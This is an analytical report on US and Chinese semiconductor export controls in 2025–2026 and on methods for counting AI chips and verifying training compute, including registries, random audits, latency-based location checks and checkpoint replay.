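Without EUV machines, SMIC makes Huawei's processors by exposing the same layer to DUV light several times, with a slightly different pattern each time. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous ones, which adds chances to spoil the wafer. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. At that yield, SMIC would need twice as many wafers as a foundry with the usual yield to get the same number of working dies, and each wafer would take longer.

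David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, believes Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with these machines. They can still build more production lines and join several dies in one package. That would raise the number of accelerators, but each calculation would use more energy and silicon than on Nvidia's newest chips.

Memory is the other likely limit on Huawei's production. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can no longer sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) freely in China, and Chinese makers are still trying to produce it in large quantities. Public figures on their output are scarce. Once Huawei has used up its imported HBM, its production will depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers improve, regardless of how many processor dies SMIC can make.

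### The H200, which the US government allowed and the Chinese government held up

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, changed its policy in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials now review each application for such chips on its merits, where previously they presumed they would refuse.

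The rule sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 (JD Supra, 2026). Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well above the limit.

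Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. A seller may ship at most half as many chips to China as it ships to US customers, and the exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American buyers. The Chinese customer must screen its users, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

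BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports of the same chips from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres. In July a senior US official told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government began to grant import licences, but ByteDance and Tencent had to keep outside mainland China most of the chips they were allowed to buy (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Reuters reported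 that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (cited in Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that each chip costs $25,600, so those sales would cover about 94,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost more than $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the reported figure of 600,000 is too high.

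The US government's checks on buyers also had gaps. The New York Times found that New Matrix, a company that passed them, had an address in an empty building near Beijing and owners with ties to an investment firm under US trade restrictions. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the government had approved other buyers with similar ties.

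### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For several years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while direct sales to China collapsed. Data centres there served Chinese customers over the internet, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

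A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this business. Anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a US licence if they know that it will give companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, so the threshold is:

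12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

This is less than 4 per cent of a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A Chinese developer could rent a smaller number in each of many data centres, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share work. Unconnected sites would be of little use for training one large model.

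The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to serve a large Chinese customer, its operator needs permission for the change of use. Operators that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers and keep records of the checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is an example of the panopticon effect, since American companies collect information about foreign cloud customers that US officials could not easily gather themselves. Most exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. Foundries and packaging companies face stricter checks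 on unfamiliar chip designers, which should make it harder for a restricted company to order chips through a front company.

Courts may have to decide whether BIS has the authority to restrict remote access to chips. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says its rules have prohibited some of these services since 2023.

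The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. While packaging and memory limit production, an export control mostly changes who gets the chips and costs the seller little, though it would cost Nvidia much more in a glut.

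### Three bills in the US defence budget

In early December 2026 leaders in both houses of Congress agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell or above to China for at least 18 months. The Trump administration has not allowed such sales, but under present law it could change its mind. The bill also covers rented access.
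- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported AI chips, such as a location check.
- The Match Act would extend equipment controls to most of the DUV machines that China can still buy, and to other tools.

None of the three was law yet. The Match Act is the most disputed because it depends on foreign companies. The Senate version gives the US government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign companies' sales itself. The Senate version also required officials to refuse licences for servicing machines at certain Chinese factories. Lawmakers have since softened this, so toolmakers would need permission rather than face an outright ban.

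The Dutch government openly opposes the bill, and the European Commission has called on Congress to drop it. ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. If the United States imposed the controls anyway, ASML would probably comply, because it needs American parts and customers. But the Netherlands might then be less willing to cooperate on the next control, and ASML would have a reason to reduce the American content of its machines.

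### Do the controls slow China down or pay for its replacement suppliers?

Supporters of the controls can point to the 5 per cent share of world computing power and to SMIC's low yield. Huawei's output is also small compared with Nvidia's. Even if each of the 572,000 accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 matched an H100, together they would provide less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia would sell in half a year at its late-2025 rate.

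Opponents of the controls point to the growth of Chinese suppliers. Huawei's shipments in that half-year were up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Every sale that the controls take from an American or Dutch company gives a Chinese competitor revenue, experience and a customer willing to test an inferior product. A chipmaker normally has little reason to help a new toolmaker find faults in its tools, but it has no choice once it loses its foreign supplier.

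A Townhall article by a legislator who voted for the 1998 controls on satellite exports compares them with current export controls. Congress made communications satellites subject to the same export rules as weapons. European manufacturers then sold satellites without American parts, advertised as free of US restrictions, and American companies lost business. The comparison fits ordinary chipmaking tools fairly well, because several countries make them, but it fits EUV machines badly, since only ASML makes those.

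What the controls have achieved depends heavily on what China would have done without them. US officials justified the H200 sales partly by arguing that they would strengthen American technology abroad, and Nvidia warned that its absence from China would help Chinese competitors. If Chinese buyers had remained free to choose, many would probably have bought Nvidia's chips. But the Chinese government set up its first large fund for the chip industry in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, and in 2026 it kept out most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell. This weakens the claim that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The controls may still have caused China's move away from those chips, because the government may have turned the H200s away after American supply proved unreliable.

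The effects of export controls differ by stage of the supply chain. Chinese chip designers have replaced Nvidia in part of their home market within a few years, though with fewer and slower chips. Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground more slowly and remain far behind in lithography. Controls on EUV machines have therefore delayed China much more, relative to the sales lost, than controls on finished chips.

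DUV machines lie between these cases, and wider restrictions on them would have a large side effect on the supply of chips for cars and consumer electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in these products, and could not easily expand that production without new machines. Hindustan Times concludes that the Match Act would harm Western companies while doing little to slow China. The harm to Western companies is well supported, but it is less certain that the act would do little to slow China, because SMIC cannot make AI processors without DUV machines, spare parts and maintenance.

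### China's restrictions on gallium

China also has a chokepoint in minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Akimitsu puts the country-level concentration index for gallium production at close to 9,800. Gallium is used in power electronics, radar and some lasers for optical links. AI processors are mainly silicon, so a cutoff would first affect the equipment around them.

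In December 2024, shortly after the US restrictions on memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. In 2025 China added controls on rare earth metals, and the pressure helped persuade the US government to back down in that year's trade war. The two presidents agreed to a truce in October 2025, and China suspended its 2024 ban the following month.

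Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. China's handling of its gallium ban fits this definition closely. In November 2026, days after the US government announced its rule on rented chips, China extended the ban's suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the US rule, and the short extension keeps the ban available for the next negotiation.

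Even while China's export ban is suspended, exporters need a Chinese licence, and sales to the US military or for military purposes remain illegal (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Chinese officials can use licensing to learn which foreign companies need gallium and for what, as well as to block exports.

China's control of gallium should be easier to break than ASML's control of advanced lithography. Aluminium ore contains small amounts of gallium, which refiners extract as a by-product. Akimitsu therefore argues that China's dominance comes from building refining capacity and not from geology. Other countries also process aluminium ore and could add extraction equipment to their refineries. But world demand is small, and a new producer could lose its investment if China resumed cheap exports, so governments would probably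 have to guarantee a price or build up reserves.

### How long a chokepoint lasts after a government uses it

| Input withheld | First use | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines to China | 2019 | No Chinese machine in commercial use after seven years |
| Advanced AI chips to China | 2022 | Huawei passed Nvidia in China in 2025, but the country's total remains small |
| HBM to China | 2024 | Stocks softened the effect; large-scale domestic supply still uncertain |
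| Gallium to the United States | 2024 | Ban suspended after less than a year, in return for concessions |

These four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and all are still unfolding. They suggest that a chokepoint lasts longest when building a substitute requires many rare skills at once, as it does for the mirrors, lasers and light source in EUV lithography. Even that protection is temporary, as Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips.

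Advance warning shortens the effect of export controls by giving buyers time to stockpile. The memory rule would have had a more severe effect if Chinese buyers had not been able to stockpile first, and the Match Act's negotiation period of up to eight months would give them another chance to do so. A government that needs its allies' consent can hardly avoid giving this warning, because it has to negotiate before it can act.

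A threat to restrict exports can remain effective for longer than a ban. China won concessions with its mineral controls, then suspended the most severe ones before foreign refiners had time to replace Chinese supply. But buyers who have to wait every few months for another extension of the suspension also have a reason to find other suppliers, so the threat loses some force with each extension.

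Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that states could overuse these tools and that their targets would respond. When a target builds its own suppliers, the state imposing controls loses information about the target's supply as well as the power to cut it off. This is one argument for using controls sparingly while suppliers are few. US officials can demand many of the records that Nvidia and TSMC keep of the chips they make, but they have no such access to the sales records of Huawei and SMIC.

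## How to count AI chips from the factory to the data centre

No government or company has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's totals are estimates, mostly derived from revenue and prices. An authority with access to the factories could count much more exactly with a material balance, the method that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. For each site and period, they calculate how much should be there:

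opening stock + items received − items shipped − items scrapped = expected closing stock

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material that should be on site with the amount they find. A shortfall means someone has lost, miscounted or diverted material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry of AI chips to this nuclear accounting. Chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

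### A balance for 1,000 wafers

Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 logic wafers for a chip with two processor dies and eight memory stacks, like Nvidia's B200. The table assumes that each wafer holds 60 dies, that 70 per cent of the dies pass their tests and that 95 per cent of packages succeed. These yields are close to the ones Epoch AI uses.

| Step | Quantity | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
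| Logic wafers started | 1,000 | Foundry |
| Good dies | 42,000 of 60,000 | Foundry and chip designer |
| Memory stacks received | 168,000 | Memory makers and packaging company |
| Packages started | 21,000 | Packaging company |
| Packages finished | 19,950 | Packaging company |
| Chips shipped | 19,950, less unsold stock | Chip designer or its partner, such as Broadcom |
| Chips installed | 19,950, less chips in transit or storage | Server makers, distributors and data-centre operators |
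| Chips retired | About 90 a year | Data-centre operators |

The last row uses a failure rate from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, so inspectors would have reason to look more closely at an operator that reported 5 per cent of its chips as broken every year.

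A foundry that wanted to hide chips could understate its yield. If it reported 65 per cent instead of 70, it would have 3,000 unreported dies, enough for 1,500 chips. The false figure would be plausible because yields on advanced wafers vary widely. But the foundry would also need 12,000 memory stacks for these chips, and the memory makers' records would show that it had received more stacks than its reported chips required.

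Falsely reported packaging failures are harder to detect. If 95 per cent of packages succeeded but the packaging company reported 90, it could keep 1,050 finished chips, and the figures for dies, memory and packaging wafers would all still balance. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the failed packages before anyone destroyed them. TSMC makes the dies and also does most of the packaging, so the memory makers' records are the main independent check on its figures.

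A factory count also includes unsold chips. Epoch AI estimates that US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025. At the end of that year, Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock. A count based only on sales would leave out these chips until Nvidia sold them.

Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to their final owners and others through server makers or distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name three large distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which sell to many small resellers around the world. BIS, the US export control agency, has export licences and shipping declarations, but these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now.

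### Few factories to watch, whoever designs the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced AI chips in 2024. They propose that inspectors follow new chips from these plants to the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a similar figure, fewer than two dozen plants for all chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Both figures leave out separate memory and packaging plants, and the number of plants is rising as TSMC and its rivals build more.

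Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most contain few AI chips or none. A developer could also split a training run among several small sites. They think searching might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but it would be less reliable than tracking chips.

Another proposal is to track EUV machines, which its supporters expect would prevent secret chip production for years. That expectation is too optimistic for China, where SMIC makes AI processors with older lithography machines. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories as well as records of where ASML's EUV machines are.

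When developers buy from more chip designers, inspectors must deal with more companies but hardly any more factories. Anthropic's four chip families involve seven designers and design partners, but TSMC makes the processor dies for all four, so its wafer records would cover every family.

Factory records are especially useful for Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies install most of their chips in their own data centres, so there are no sales to count. Outside partners handle production, and chips that have not yet shipped do not appear in either company's accounts.

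Epoch AI has to estimate the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue. For one quarter in early 2026, Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue, about 40 per cent of it from networking. That left $6.4 billion for custom processors. Epoch AI assumes that TPUs made up 85 per cent of this amount, or about $5.5 billion, and uses estimated prices to convert that revenue into a number of chips. It estimates 441,000 TPUs and considers it 90 per cent likely that the true number is between 261,000 and 628,000.

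### How many chips an error could hide

To judge by Epoch AI's prices, a packaging wafer holds 15 or 16 packages the size of a B200. With 16 packages per wafer, an error of 1 per cent in a year's output of 600,000 wafers would be:

0.01 × 600,000 × 16 = 96,000 chips

If these chips were B200s, they would have about as much computing power as 219,000 H100s, enough for almost eleven clusters of 20,000 H100s each. A count accurate to within 1 per cent could therefore still miss several very large clusters.

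Public estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity are uncertain by much more than 1 per cent. According to the analysts Epoch AI relies on, TSMC could package between 35,000 and 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could package between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers in 2025. The difference of 90,000 wafers is enough for 1.4 million large packages, 15 times as many as a 1 per cent error would represent.

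Estimates based on sales are no more precise. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a range of 580,000 to 797,000 for Nvidia's H100s and H200s combined. It warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally. It gives no range for Amazon's chips, including the Trainium2, and soon had to correct its estimate of how many Trainium2s there were.

TSMC's records would remove most of the uncertainty about wafers. Inspectors would still have to check the scrap and find out where the finished chips went.

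### Registries and random checks

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers register every high-performance chip when they make it and that owners record each later transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers.

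The latter paper argues that inspectors would not need to check every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many. If an owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of its registered chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of them is about 0.95ⁿ. A sample of 59 would therefore include at least one missing chip with 95 per cent probability, whether the owner had registered 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to reach the same probability.

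The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the group put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to replace machines it had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against such tricks by switching on the chips in their sample and requesting an attestation, a reply that each chip signs with its own secret key.

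Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner that had moved its chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. BIS could lend replacements during the check, and data centres already swap out faulty chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify fake chips, so the paper suggests starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

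### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check uses the time that a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

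If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several landmarks together can narrow down the location. This may not be precise enough near a border, where the paper suggests that owners could install antennas for satellite checks.

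Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use fast private cables to make a distant chip seem close. This would fool a checker who expected the delays of ordinary internet traffic. The checker could prevent this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Even at that speed, a chip that answered within 5 milliseconds would have to be within 750 kilometres.

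A stolen key is a more serious problem, because another device near the landmark could use it to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can protect their keys from a well-resourced government, and in 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two more years. Checks on existing chips are therefore more useful against commercial smugglers than for verifying a treaty between rival states.

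The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. But a chip in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond. Inspectors also need a registry to know which chips should respond.

### What governments and companies had tried by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
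|---|---|
| Foundries report to BIS every quarter on certain chip designers | In force, but mainly identifies customers |
| Data centres keep inventory logs and report twice a year | In force for foreign data centres with a special US approval |
| Cloud companies install Nvidia's tracking software | Nvidia has announced it for some customers outside the United States |
| Exported chips need location checks or inventories | In the Chip Security Act, not yet law |
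| BIS keeps a central registry and requests random returns | Proposed |
| An international body registers chips at the factory | Proposed |

Nvidia introduced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. At first, customers could choose whether to use it. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline. NVIDIA (2026) presented the software on its technical blog in May. By November, Nvidia required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

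On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software covers Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the software does not include attestation for them. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or how it would verify locations during audits.

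Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024 alone, so the software covers only a small fraction of Nvidia's chips.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that under the committee's version, the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits instead of requiring companies to build location tracking into their chips.

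Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that companies would have up to a year to comply and that owners could prepare for periodic audits. The second point is sound, because an owner with advance warning could bring chips back for the audit. Rehman, who has no legal training, also regrets that the bill allows but does not require the government to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. This record would be close to the registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose, but would cover only exported chips.

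The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it now requires customers to use software that can locate its chips, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

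### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about 25 per cent, and roughly four-fifths of its computing power came from TPUs. If the other four split their combined 46 per cent equally, the five companies' squared shares would add up to a concentration index of about 1,150. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than manufacturing, but inspectors could still locate most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five companies.

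These shares are also estimates. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' figures. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each. Epoch AI also uses capital spending as a rough check. Analysts had put Meta's share at 11 per cent in 2024, and Epoch AI raised it for 2025 because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom.

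Epoch AI counts custom chips as the property of the company that designed them. This will become less accurate as Google sells TPUs and Broadcom leases them to Anthropic. A chip's owner is also often not its user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so inspectors would need rental contracts as well as a registry to find out who uses a chip, and other evidence to find out what it is computing.

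The other 29 per cent amounts to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own just over 5 percentage points of this share, and the rest belongs to xAI, neoclouds and many other buyers for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown. A hidden cluster would be easier to assemble from these chips than from a hyperscaler's. Nvidia's new requirement applies to part of this group.

### Chips that no count covers

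Epoch AI's count lists smuggled chips under the wrong owners and leaves out smaller designers. A registry would have a larger gap because it would omit chips sold before it began. Epoch AI's data start in 2022, two years after Nvidia introduced the A100. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, with the computing power of 221,000 H100s. If it also sold 700,000 in 2020 and 2021 combined, those chips would add only about 1 per cent to the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but inspectors would still have to find them.

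A registry that began in January 2027 would miss far more computing power. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, and another year of sales at the late-2025 rate would bring the total to 38 million. If sales stayed at that rate, unregistered chips would still make up half of all computing power at the end of 2028. If total computing power instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, their share would fall to 9 per cent.

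A registry would therefore need a census of existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census would reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and chip makers have sales records. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be quite difficult at first, since millions of chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. The optimistic view is convincing for chips owned by hyperscalers, but much less so for chips that passed through several resellers. Scher and Thiergart would rely partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers for those.

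## How to verify a training run on several makes of chip

A registry can show who has which chips, but not what the chips are computing. Regulators need to know this to enforce rules that apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

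Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification down into claims that inspectors can test separately. For a single training run, this leads to five checks:

1. The developer declares the run.
2. Inspectors confirm which chips it used.
3. They estimate how much computation the chips did.
4. They test whether the workload was the one declared.
5. They make sure that nothing large ran elsewhere.

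A developer that wants to break a rule will look for the weakest check, so even an excellent test of the workload is of little use if nobody can account for a fifth of the chips. Someone who only wants to know how one model was trained does not need to account for all the chips.

### Declaring the run and confirming the chips

The declaration describes the model, the training data and their order, the code, the random seed and the checkpoints. Developers regard most of this as secret, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that they hand over only hashes at first. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The developer keeps the files but cannot alter them unnoticed.

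A run on several chip families needs a separate entry for each, listing the cloud provider, the number of chips, the software versions, the number format and the part of the training it did. If one family took over from another, inspectors also have to confirm that the new chips started from the weights the old ones produced. Engineers usually rearrange a checkpoint for the new cluster, which changes its hash, so inspectors can't confirm this by comparing hashes alone. The developer would also have to submit the conversion program so that inspectors can repeat the conversion.

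Inspectors can check which chips were used by comparing serial numbers with a registry and asking cloud providers for the records of chip types, chip-hours and network layout that they already keep for billing. Each provider has records only for its own data centres, so inspectors need records for the same dates from every provider named in the declaration. They also need to inspect any data centre the developer runs itself.

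### Estimating the computation

Suppose a developer trained a model for 25 days on 30,000 fast chips, which can each do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 60,000 slow chips, which can each do 0.65 × 10¹⁵. These speeds are close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell and Amazon's Trainium2 in 16-bit arithmetic. To calculate the total number of operations, inspectors multiply the number of chips of each type by their speed, their utilisation and the 2.16 million seconds in 25 days, then add the results. Suppose they know only that utilisation was between 30 and 45 per cent.

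| | Fast chips | Slow chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 1.62 × 10²⁶ | 0.84 × 10²⁶ | 2.46 × 10²⁶ |
| At 30% utilisation | 0.49 × 10²⁶ | 0.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.74 × 10²⁶ |
| At 45% utilisation | 0.73 × 10²⁶ | 0.38 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Some researchers have recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the EU. This run would cross it at an average utilisation of 40.6 per cent, so it could fall on either side.

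Each chip family also has its own utilisation figure. If the fast chips ran at 45 per cent and the slow ones at 30, the total would be 0.98 × 10²⁶, just under the threshold. The fast chips are a third of the chips but provide two-thirds of the computing power, so inspectors with little time should measure their utilisation first.

The number format can matter even more. If the fast chips used 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the same utilisation range would give 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, all above the threshold.

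Inspectors can also estimate the total from the model, without knowing anything about the chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Suppose the developer declares a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, of which 300 billion work on each token, and 50 trillion tokens of data:

6 × 300 billion × 50 trillion = 0.9 × 10²⁶

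This is below the threshold and implies an average utilisation of 36.5 per cent, which is plausible. But if the developer had used 60 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the utilisation 44 per cent, which is also plausible. Inspectors cannot detect the missing 10 trillion tokens from the hardware estimate, so they need evidence of what the chips computed.

Operation counters on the chips would not be enough by themselves to verify a training run. Engineers often have chips repeat a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations the model needs from those the hardware carries out, and a counter records the second, larger number. A rule has to specify which number it refers to.

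### Replaying parts of the run

Shavit proposes that inspectors repeat short pieces of the training and compare the results. The method has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops the work and records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the recorded hashes and ask for the transcript that explains them.
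4. They pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, repeat the training in between and check that they arrive close to the later one.

Repeating the training requires a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both the inspectors and the developer accept. The inspectors make sure that nobody has tampered with the cluster, and the developer controls its outside connections so that little more than a pass or fail result can leave.

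Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence within 30 days of a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly larger than the example. They would need to check 60 chips a year if the owner had 100,000, and about 6,000 if it had ten million. The calculation assumes that every chip is as fast as an H100 and records its weights about once every ten days. In a mixed fleet, inspectors should draw a separate sample from each family. In the example, a simple random sample would pick slow chips two-thirds of the time, although they provide only a third of the computing power.

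Replaying segments of a run takes a lot of storage and computation. With a checkpoint every 48 minutes, the interval Ant Group used for a trillion-weight model, a 25-day run has 750 segments. At 16 bytes per weight, the checkpoints take up 12,000 terabytes. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, a random sample of 59 would very probably include one, but replaying 59 segments takes almost 8 per cent of the computation of the original run. A trusted cluster a tenth the size of the developer's would need about 20 days to replay them. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

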